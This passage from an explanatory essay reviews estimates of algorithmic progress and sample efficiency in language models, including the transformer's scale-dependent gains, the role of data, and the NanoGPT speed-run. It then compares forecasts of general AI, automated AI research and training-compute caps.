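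The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing an older kind of network with a transformer, would give a 21.7-fold total gain, but the team measured a 7.9-fold gain when it undid all the changes at once.

Some innovations were too hard to test in this setup, so the team took estimates from other papers. Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters on each token, improve efficiency by a factor of about 2. Better tokenisers, which split text into tokens, add a factor of perhaps 1.6, and better data adds up to 3. Combined with the gains measured in the experiments, these estimates explain a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

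Most of the explanation seems to be that one gain grows with scale. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and has to squeeze everything it will need later into a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. Gundlach's team trained both kinds of network at many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss each could reach with $C$ operations:

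$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponents look similar, but the difference between them matters more and more as $C$ grows. To see how much, we can pick a compute budget for the transformer, work out its loss, and ask how much compute an LSTM would need to match it:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above the minimum | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Ratio |
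|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.83 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

Both algorithms stay the same from row to row and only the amount of compute changes, yet the transformer's advantage grows about sixfold with every hundredfold increase in compute. Anyone who measured progress against LSTMs while developers scaled up would record steady algorithmic gains, even if nobody had invented anything after the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at the same factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

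The balance between parameters and data has a similar effect. Kaplan's advice to favour bigger models did little harm in small training runs, but it wasted more compute as runs grew. At the typical compute budget of a notable model in 2023, which the team estimates at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, switching to Chinchilla's balance cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Switching from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's advice cut it by a factor of 352, and all other changes by a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes cut it by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year since 2012. Measured in doublings, 88% of the total gain comes from the switches to transformers and to Chinchilla's balance, the two changes whose value depends on scale.

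These numbers come from very small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and, by the usual $6ND$ rule, took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations to train, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by a factor of 65,000 in compute. The total would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

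Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer could match a 2014 recurrent model at translating English into French with 61 times less compute, a comparison that involves no extrapolation. In 2020, Kaplan's team found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach's experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they may understate the advantage of transformers on longer text.

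LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks trained by gradient descent. If these results are roughly right, the choice between them has mattered more than all the other improvements of the period combined. Judging how well neural networks in general can learn from the standard design of the time is therefore risky.

### Faster estimates for recent models

Studies of models released since 2023 tend to find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They looked at three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to see how much capability extra compute buys. On average, multiplying compute by $e$ (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. The leading models were improving by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. Getting the same improvement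 from compute alone would take

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

times as much each year.

The result depends heavily on the first number. The Llama 2 family alone implies a rate of 4 times a year, the Llama 3.1 family implies 20 times, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50 times. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict.

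In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated even faster gains. For each of a series of capability levels, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of 60 in an average weighted by his judgement of which levels were most informative. He expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

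Scher's estimate measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability with little compute. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because the developer of a small model can distil it from a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho's group excluded distilled models from its 2025 study for this reason, but developers don't always reveal how much of their training text came from another model.

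Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also complicate the comparison. Gundlach's team cites one estimate that this helps about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute. But much of the computation has moved from training to use, where these studies don't count it.

Looking for the model that used the least training compute at each level of performance can also produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. As Epoch AI notes, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

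Estimates of efficiency gains depend heavily on which models are compared, as Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) show in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period, or roughly 3 times a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and by nearly 8,000 if small developers are included.

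Efficiency also varied widely within a single company. After allowing for differences in date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Given this variation, picking the model that used the least compute at each date will make progress look fast. At the frontier, by contrast, the compute behind the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and scale explained 80 to 90% of performance.

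Ho's own best guess is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year when training after pretraining is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He finds that rate hard to reconcile with the algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs aren't very different.

### How much of it is data

Better training data could account for much of the difference. Ho credits the best version of this argument to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas developers now filter their text heavily, write synthetic examples of the tasks they care about, and pay experts for more examples. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If this argument is right, a modern network trained on the text used in 2019 would perform much worse than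 one trained on current data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training text with the gains from better recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. For models trained with $10^{19}$ operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed for the same results by a factor of 12. Moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

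Multiplying these would give 44, but the reported yearly rate for both changes together, 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over six years. So the savings overlap here too, and the new recipe helped much less when added to the new data than it did by itself.

The experiment also shows that "better" data partly means data closer to the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older Reddit-based text, presumably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions about everyday subjects. It might have done better on a test of programming. The 2025 collection, by contrast, consists of text that a classifier picked out as likely to improve a model's performance.

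Filtering may help large models less, because they have spare capacity for low-quality text and need more text than a strict filter lets through. Patel and Han also think that saving compute was never the main value of work on the models, and that much of this work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

A later part of *Physics of Language Models* does provide some evidence from larger models. It tests Canon layers, a small addition to a transformer that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. In models with 8 billion parameters, the layers cut the training text needed by about 30%. With better data too, such a model matched the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 using about a fifteenth as many training tokens. If the two savings multiply, the layers account for a factor of about 1.4 and the data for about 10.

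In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) sorts the improvements by type and reaches a similar view. He thinks changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 in total. Adapting software to particular chips can save a lot, but only up to a limit, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. He puts methods for handling longer text and changes such as reasoning in separate categories because their value is hard to express as a saving in compute.

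Byrnes's test case is nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that this factor might break down into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for chip-specific tricks and 8 for better data. These numbers are guesses that multiply to the right total. Byrnes notes that he has never trained a language model, and an earlier version of his post put the gain from learning methods at 3 to 5, while the current version puts it at 10.

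Byrnes also suspects that some insiders count the same gain twice when they estimate efficiency improvements. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts the share of time they spend computing from 60% to 40%. If engineers then raise that share back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement. But they have only restored normal use of the chips, and the company's growth in compute already includes the new ones.

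Patel also cites how quickly open models catch up with the leading ones as evidence for the importance of data. This argument has some force, because a rival can train on a leading model's answers without knowing how its developer built it. But rivals could also catch up by using published algorithms. Ho points out that how quickly DeepSeek approached the performance of OpenAI's o1 is less surprising if methods in general improve several times a year, and that distillation may have contributed. Fast catching up therefore shows that the advantage is easy to copy, but not whether it comes from data or algorithms.

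### The NanoGPT speed-run

In the NanoGPT speed-run, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. Because the text is fixed, faster training can't come from better data. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters on any token, which is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2.

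The contest started from Karpathy's reconstruction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens to train. By January 2025, the record was 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. The time had fallen 15-fold and the number of tokens nearly 14-fold, so processing each token faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. By March 2026, after 77 records, the time had fallen about 30-fold in total. Nearly all of this reduction came from doing fewer operations. Changes to the network's design contributed the most, and the contest also produced the Muon optimiser.

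The thirtyfold gain in less than two years is faster than almost any estimate above, but the baseline used a 2019 design, and many of the early records came from adding improvements that other developers had already adopted. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is about 1.6 times a year. That is close to the rate in Patel and Han's experiment, which also included gains from better data.

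The speed-run probably overstates how much a developer of large models could save. Entrants tune everything to one loss target at one small size, and Jordan expects some of the tricks not to work at larger scale. The size limit covers only the parameters used on each token, so entrants can add big lookup tables that take almost no computation. Even so, a 30-fold gain with the text held fixed is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's limit of tenfold, and it suggests that "mostly data" is too strong a summary for small models.

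### Learning more from the same text

In the speed-run, the model size is fixed, so using fewer tokens is almost the same as using fewer operations. For most of the other estimates, the effect on sample efficiency has to be calculated from the reduction in compute. If a developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant, parameters and tokens grow together, so compute grows with the square of the data. A method that reduces compute by a factor of $r$ then reduces data by a factor of only $\sqrt{r}$.

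By this rule, a transformer trained with $10^{18}$ operations needs about a tenth as much text as an equally good LSTM. The recipes in Patel and Han's experiment, which cut compute by a factor of 3.7, cut the text needed by a factor of 1.9. Even a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency would cut the text needed only about 150-fold. That is small beside the gap between language models and people, and some of the reduction would come from better text.

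The 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues seems to give sample efficiency a larger role, attributing several times as much of the improvement to better use of data as to better use of parameters. But the method can't separate improvements in how much networks learn from the same text from improvements in the text itself, and Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

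A design can also save data without saving much compute. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a transformer that processes text twice, feeding information from the first pass into the second, which takes about 25% more computation for the same text. It reaches the same loss as an ordinary transformer of the same size with fewer tokens and about 10% less total compute. But a developer with plenty of text could use the additional computation to train a larger ordinary model and do about as well.

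For most of this period, developers had plenty of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, training sets grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of tokens per parameter rose well past the compute-optimal ratio. Few developers of large language models therefore had a reason to look for methods that use more compute to reduce the data needed.

Sample efficiency improved more clearly where data were limited. In 2021, Florian Dorner found that the experience needed to reach a given score in video games and simulated robotics halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network from Yann LeCun's team that read handwritten digits. He cut its errors by 60% using modern training methods, while keeping the network the same size.

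*The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) claims that it isn't clear sample efficiency in training has improved much over the last few years, and that developers have mostly widened and improved the data. For large language models, that is probably close to right. The transformer increased how much a network learns from a given text, and the speed-run found further gains at small scale, but most of the recorded gains since the transformer came from better data and from using it at a scale where its advantage is larger. The five- to thirteenfold savings in the fixed-data experiments suggest that progress was slow at least partly because saving data wasn't developers' main goal.

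## What learning efficiency implies for the pace towards general AI

People who agree that language models need far more data than humans do still disagree widely about what this implies for general AI. Some expect models to take over most office work anyway. Others expect a small laboratory to make a sudden jump to superintelligence, and still others expect no general AI for decades. These forecasts depend less on the size of the gap than on how expensive it is to supply the extra data and how hard it would be to close the gap.

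### One training run, billions of uses

Patel thinks companies can make a lot of money from models that learn very inefficiently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would die before finishing and could work on only one project at a time. A model can read all that code in one training run, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Since much white-collar work consists of common tasks that developers can train models to do in advance, Patel concludes that inefficient learning need not stop companies from automating it.

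An invented example shows when this works. Suppose a company spends $60 million on expert-written examples and $40 million on compute to teach a model one office task. A person does the task for $50. The model does it for $10, including the cost of checking its work, so each use saves $40 and the company needs 2.5 million uses to break even. The last column shows what would happen if the model learned so efficiently that teaching it cost only $1 million:

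| Uses per year | Time to recover $100 million | Time to recover $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 5 million | 6 months | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 250 years | 2.5 years |

Better learning makes almost no difference to the most common task, but it decides whether anyone would automate the rarest one.

The figures in the table also depend on the task staying the same. Suppose the rules for the task in the middle row change every three months, and the company has to repeat the training each time. Each version of the model then handles 1.25 million uses and saves $50 million, half of what it cost to train, whereas a human employee might learn the new rules in an afternoon.

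For some work, developers can't get enough examples at a reasonable price. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Robotics companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended work.

The example counts the full cost of training for every new task, which is unfair to a model that could learn the new rules by reading a memo and would need no retraining. The "Dissolving" post therefore argues that people's efficient learning protects a job only if automating the job costs more than the wages it would save, and if the work also changes faster than developers can retrain a model or the model can adapt from its prompt.

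Patel thinks AI developers still do a lot of training task by task. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. How much work AI still can't do depends on the jobs as well as the models. Patel says even software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he was writing in 2026.

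Favorable economics would show only that companies can profitably automate common tasks. AI systems that learned many such tasks, each at great expense, could transform the economy and still be unable to learn the next one.

### A better algorithm on little hardware

Byrnes thinks that language models will never become general AI, but that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* is the human brain. The same brain design produced farming, science and rockets, so an algorithm that can learn all of these exists. He argues that it must be fairly simple, because the genome that specifies it is small. He also thinks it would need very little computation, perhaps a single gaming GPU.

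If both premises are right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the algorithm was known. Byrnes expects that training from random weights to adult ability would take perhaps a couple of weeks. He concludes that in two years or less, the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. In 2025, he guessed that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

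The forecast also assumes that little research would remain once the new algorithm did anything impressive. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, which he contrasts with the millions assumed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress with language models. He argues that language models become useful early by imitating human text but have trouble getting beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far past that level took little extra work. Most of the difficult research would therefore happen before outsiders noticed anything.

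Byrnes finds some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he contrasts two views of machine learning. On the first view, researchers who try a new approach soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. On the second, they need thousands of person-years to find a long list of improvements that add up to an enormous gain. He thinks language models fit the first view better, because changes to the core learning method since the transformer have added less than a factor of ten.

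He calls this weak evidence, and I agree, because the transformer was in use for years before anyone had the data and computing power to make it as capable as it is now. Byrnes replies that his future algorithm would depend much less on either. If so, language models are a poor guide to how that algorithm would develop, because their own progress depended heavily on both.

A common objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, but he lists a few simple ideas that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points out that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might still be elegant. These examples show that people could have missed a simple algorithm, but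 they don't show that one exists.

The hardware estimate is more doubtful than the idea of a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a gaming GPU can sustain $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At the common estimate of $10^{15}$ operations a second for the brain, one GPU would take about 90 years to do as much computation as a brain does in 18. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, $10^{13}$, it would take about 11 months. Finishing in two weeks would take about 2,400 GPUs on the common estimate and 24 on the low one. A single GPU is enough only if the brain does far less useful computation than most estimates suggest, as Byrnes believes, or if the new algorithm is more efficient than the brain. But many companies and universities could afford 2,400 gaming GPUs.

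A breakthrough could also be sudden even if it needed a lot of hardware. One commenter on the "Dissolving" post notes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a central part of training at every leading developer during 2025. A promising new algorithm could spread just as quickly, and the developers already have the data centres to scale it up.

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a slower transition to say what would slow it down. One candidate is the need for real-world experience, since a fast chip can replay a chess game almost instantly, but nobody can find out in two weeks whether a new company will survive its third year. People learn to run companies from a handful of such results plus a lot of reading, so waiting for results would slow a brain-like system only if it needed many more of them than a person does.

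### The same missing algorithm, much further away

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but concludes that general AI isn't close. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little data, that current systems learn slowly, and that more computing power can't fix that and nobody knows what would. Bouchard puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

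One of Bouchard's main examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. The "Dissolving" post estimates that it first imitated about 18 years of human games and then played against itself for 13,300 years of game time. Professional players need only a few years, and they keep adjusting when opponents invent new tactics, whereas AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended. Developers could not supply that much experience for other skills. Psychotherapists rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons, and business negotiators don't publish their private discussions.

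The "Dissolving" post originally called Byrnes's and Bouchard's conclusions nearly opposite. After Byrnes commented that Bouchard's view sounded compatible with his own, the post's author changed the wording to say that they agree about the missing ingredient and disagree about risk and timing. The disagreement is clearer if we split the wait for general AI into the time to find the algorithm and the time to develop it. Nobody has good evidence about how long the search will take. Byrnes thinks development would take at most two years from the point where the algorithm still looks irrelevant, while Bouchard thinks it would very probably take more than seven.

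Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that somebody finds the algorithm. If developing it then takes one year, the chance of general AI is 17% within 7 years and 44% within 20 years. If development takes ten years, those chances fall to zero and 26%. Two people who agree about what is missing and how hard it is to find could therefore still disagree about whether there is a serious near-term risk, because they expect development to take different amounts of time.

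The history of language models doesn't settle how long development takes. Byrnes has pointed out to Bouchard that in 2018 language models were the subject of a couple of obscure papers, and that seven years later they could pass graduate exams in almost any field. Bouchard replies that they still weren't general AI by then.

Bouchard's very low probability is hard to justify. If nobody knows what the missing algorithm is, nobody can know that finding and developing it will take more than a few years. Bouchard also counts a system as general AI only if it needs no more data than a person, so the forecast would still be technically correct if a system could do nearly every existing job but needed enormous amounts of training.

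Some of the evidence has also changed since Bouchard made the argument in late 2025. Bouchard suggested unfamiliar video games as a test that language models would fail, but in 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, even with the standard harness. Bouchard also claimed that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI agents have since advanced the state of the art on some optimisation problems. Bouchard's point about work that keeps changing has held up better, since models still lose most of what they learn in a session when it ends.

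### Paying for each example with compute

The "Dissolving" post rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share. Its author thinks that much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and that familiar methods could close most of the rest. These methods include learned world models, replaying past experience, synthetic data, larger networks and better ways to keep learning after deployment. Most of them save data by doing more computation per example. The author therefore expects developers to close the gap gradually, using more computing power than they do today.

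The author accepts that some methods, such as the warm-up on cellular automata, save both data and compute. But as developers use up these easy gains, further savings in data will increasingly have to come from extra computation, as when a model writes new documents from old ones.

This prediction is reasonable for the methods we know about, but it can't rule out a better method that nobody has found yet. The transformer saved both data and compute when it replaced the LSTM. Before 2017, someone could have looked at the known ways to improve an LSTM and concluded that better use of data would always require more compute.

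The known methods also haven't closed the gap in practice. One commenter says the problem is solved only in the sense that transformers were 20 years before the paper that introduced them. The necessary techniques may exist, but no leading model combines them, and nobody has published a clear plan for doing so.

The post doesn't discuss one missing ingredient, planning at different time scales. Someone travelling to another city thinks about catching a train, not about each step on the way to the station. Most learned world models predict one small action at a time, so an hour-long plan requires thousands of predictions, and errors build up. Another commenter thinks that large language models probably do some planning in bigger steps internally, but has seen few designs that let an agent train on such plans.

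If the post is right, progress will be uneven, because some abilities need much less extra computation than others. Its author expects superhuman programmers well before agents with a lasting memory of what they have done. The author also thinks companies could automate many jobs quickly even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, because running another copy of a trained model can cost far less than a salary.

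### AI systems doing the research

The leading laboratories hope that AI will close the gap itself. Patel says they plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This looks circular, because research constantly involves new problems, and a system that learns slowly from new experience should be bad at it. Bouchard rejects the plan for this reason.

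But current models are well suited to some research on sample efficiency. A challenge like the Slowrun has a fixed dataset and a score that a program can compute, so an AI agent can try thousands of variations without understanding any of them deeply. Testing whether an improvement on 100 million tokens also works on 10 trillion is more expensive.

Automating research would not necessarily make progress speed up, because new discoveries get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in the number of human researchers or chips. In simplified form, their condition is

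$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

Here $r$ is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% increase in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is set to 1. The quantity $s$ is the gain in capability when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). It is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The quantity $u$ is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point of capability. The condition holds if $u$ is more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

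The next point of capability takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and achieving that without slowing down takes roughly 15% more research effort. If each point makes research 15% more productive, AI can supply all the extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point currently makes research about 9% more productive, so AI supplies around three-fifths of the extra effort, and growth in staff and chips has to supply the rest. They think the 9% figure has been rising.

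The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The team lists several estimates of this. If research effort still triples every year, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's team, at small scale | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Ho's team, 2024 | 3-fold | 15% |
| Ho, 2026, including training after pretraining | 10-fold | 7% |

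The fastest estimate implies that self-sustaining acceleration is already under way, while the slowest implies that it is far off. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold, each unit of effort produces less progress than calculated, and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is higher.

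The 9% figure is also uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. According to the team's summary, technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about 4 times. Anthropic also said that its engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

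None of these numbers measures research progress directly. People can misjudge their own productivity, and a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Cunningham and colleagues say the size of the effect is hard to interpret, although the trend is clearly upwards. They also report that in the companies' own tests, models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

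Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take 50 hours each, and AI makes one step 100 times faster but can't improve the other. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and further improvements to the fast step can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new network designs. If the missing algorithm is a new design, AI may therefore do little to speed up the search for it, even while speeding up almost everything else.

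A shortage of chips for experiments could also hold back automated researchers. The team cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. An earlier attempt to measure how much extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute was inconclusive.

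An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI systems might keep getting better at optimising algorithms but improve slowly at other jobs, because nobody had the training data for them. Whether faster AI research led to general AI, or only to systems that are extremely good at AI research, would then depend on sample efficiency.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements became valuable only as training runs grew. This makes the forecast harder still. If the number of chips stopped growing, automated researchers might find much less than past progress suggests. But more compute may also make new kinds of improvement possible, so an automated research effort that began after a big increase in compute could find many methods that don't work at today's scale.

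*Foom & Doom 1* treats all this as secondary. Byrnes expects language models to remain helpful tools for researchers, like a search engine or a programming library. He thinks any AI good enough to take over AI research would already be good at everything else, so the most important change would already have happened.

How fast AI progress accelerates also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. During this time, developers have to train, test and deploy the new system. If each improvement is 20% bigger than the last and a round takes six months, improvements become about twice as big over two years. With one-month rounds, they become about 80 times as big. Slow safety tests or long training runs could therefore keep even a self-sustaining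 process fairly gradual.

### Data, compute limits and the shape of progress

These views lead to different predictions about what governments and companies will face:

| View | Supply of data | Limits on training compute | Shape of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run serves many uses | Experts' examples stay valuable | Restrict new models, but not copies of old ones | Fast in common, stable work and slow elsewhere |
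| A sudden new algorithm | Matters much less | Nearly useless once the algorithm is known | Little warning, then a jump within two years |
| A distant new algorithm | Too scarce for many skills | Have little effect on when general AI arrives | More trained skills without general AI |
| More compute per example | Each real example gets more use | Remain effective for training | Gradual and uneven |
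| Automated AI research | May keep gains narrow | Slow progress if experiments need chips | Spurts that may fade or build on one another |

Companies that use AI at work can add to the supply of training data by recording what the models did and where people had to correct them. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their model, along with the revenue that pays for more chips and data. The extra data would help most in jobs where models are already common, and much less in work that models have barely started to do, where data is scarcest.

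Governments could try to slow AI development by limiting the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at $10^{24}$ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, after five years a run at the cap would be as good as one 243 times larger today. The agreement's designers therefore also propose restricting AI research, which they admit would be controversial. But if most improvements depend on scale, progress under the cap would be slower. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, after five years a run at the cap would be as good as one only about 8 times larger today. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than people had thought, and that the case for restricting research is weaker.

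The opposite policy would let training runs grow while trying to slow research on algorithms. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal to increase the largest runs from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ operations by 2035. Forethought expects this policy to work badly because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. If a well-built transformer is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at some scale, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, and researchers would almost certainly notice an improvement that large.

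All of this assumes that future improvements will resemble past ones. By the common estimate, a brain performs about $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations in its first 18 years, which is less than the proposed cap. If somebody found an algorithm as good as the brain's, they could train it without breaking the agreement, even if Byrnes is wrong about the single gaming GPU. He thinks the only way to stop such work would be to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and he considers such regulation too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models may help the people trying to replace them, who can present their work as the safer alternative.

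The "Dissolving" post predicts that training will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer GPU could provide, so limits on large training runs would still work. It expresses less confidence in limits on using a finished model, because a model with general intelligence might fit on a consumer GPU after being trained in a data centre, although it probably couldn't improve itself much further on that chip. Limits on training compute would then restrict who could create such a model but wouldn't stop others from running copies.
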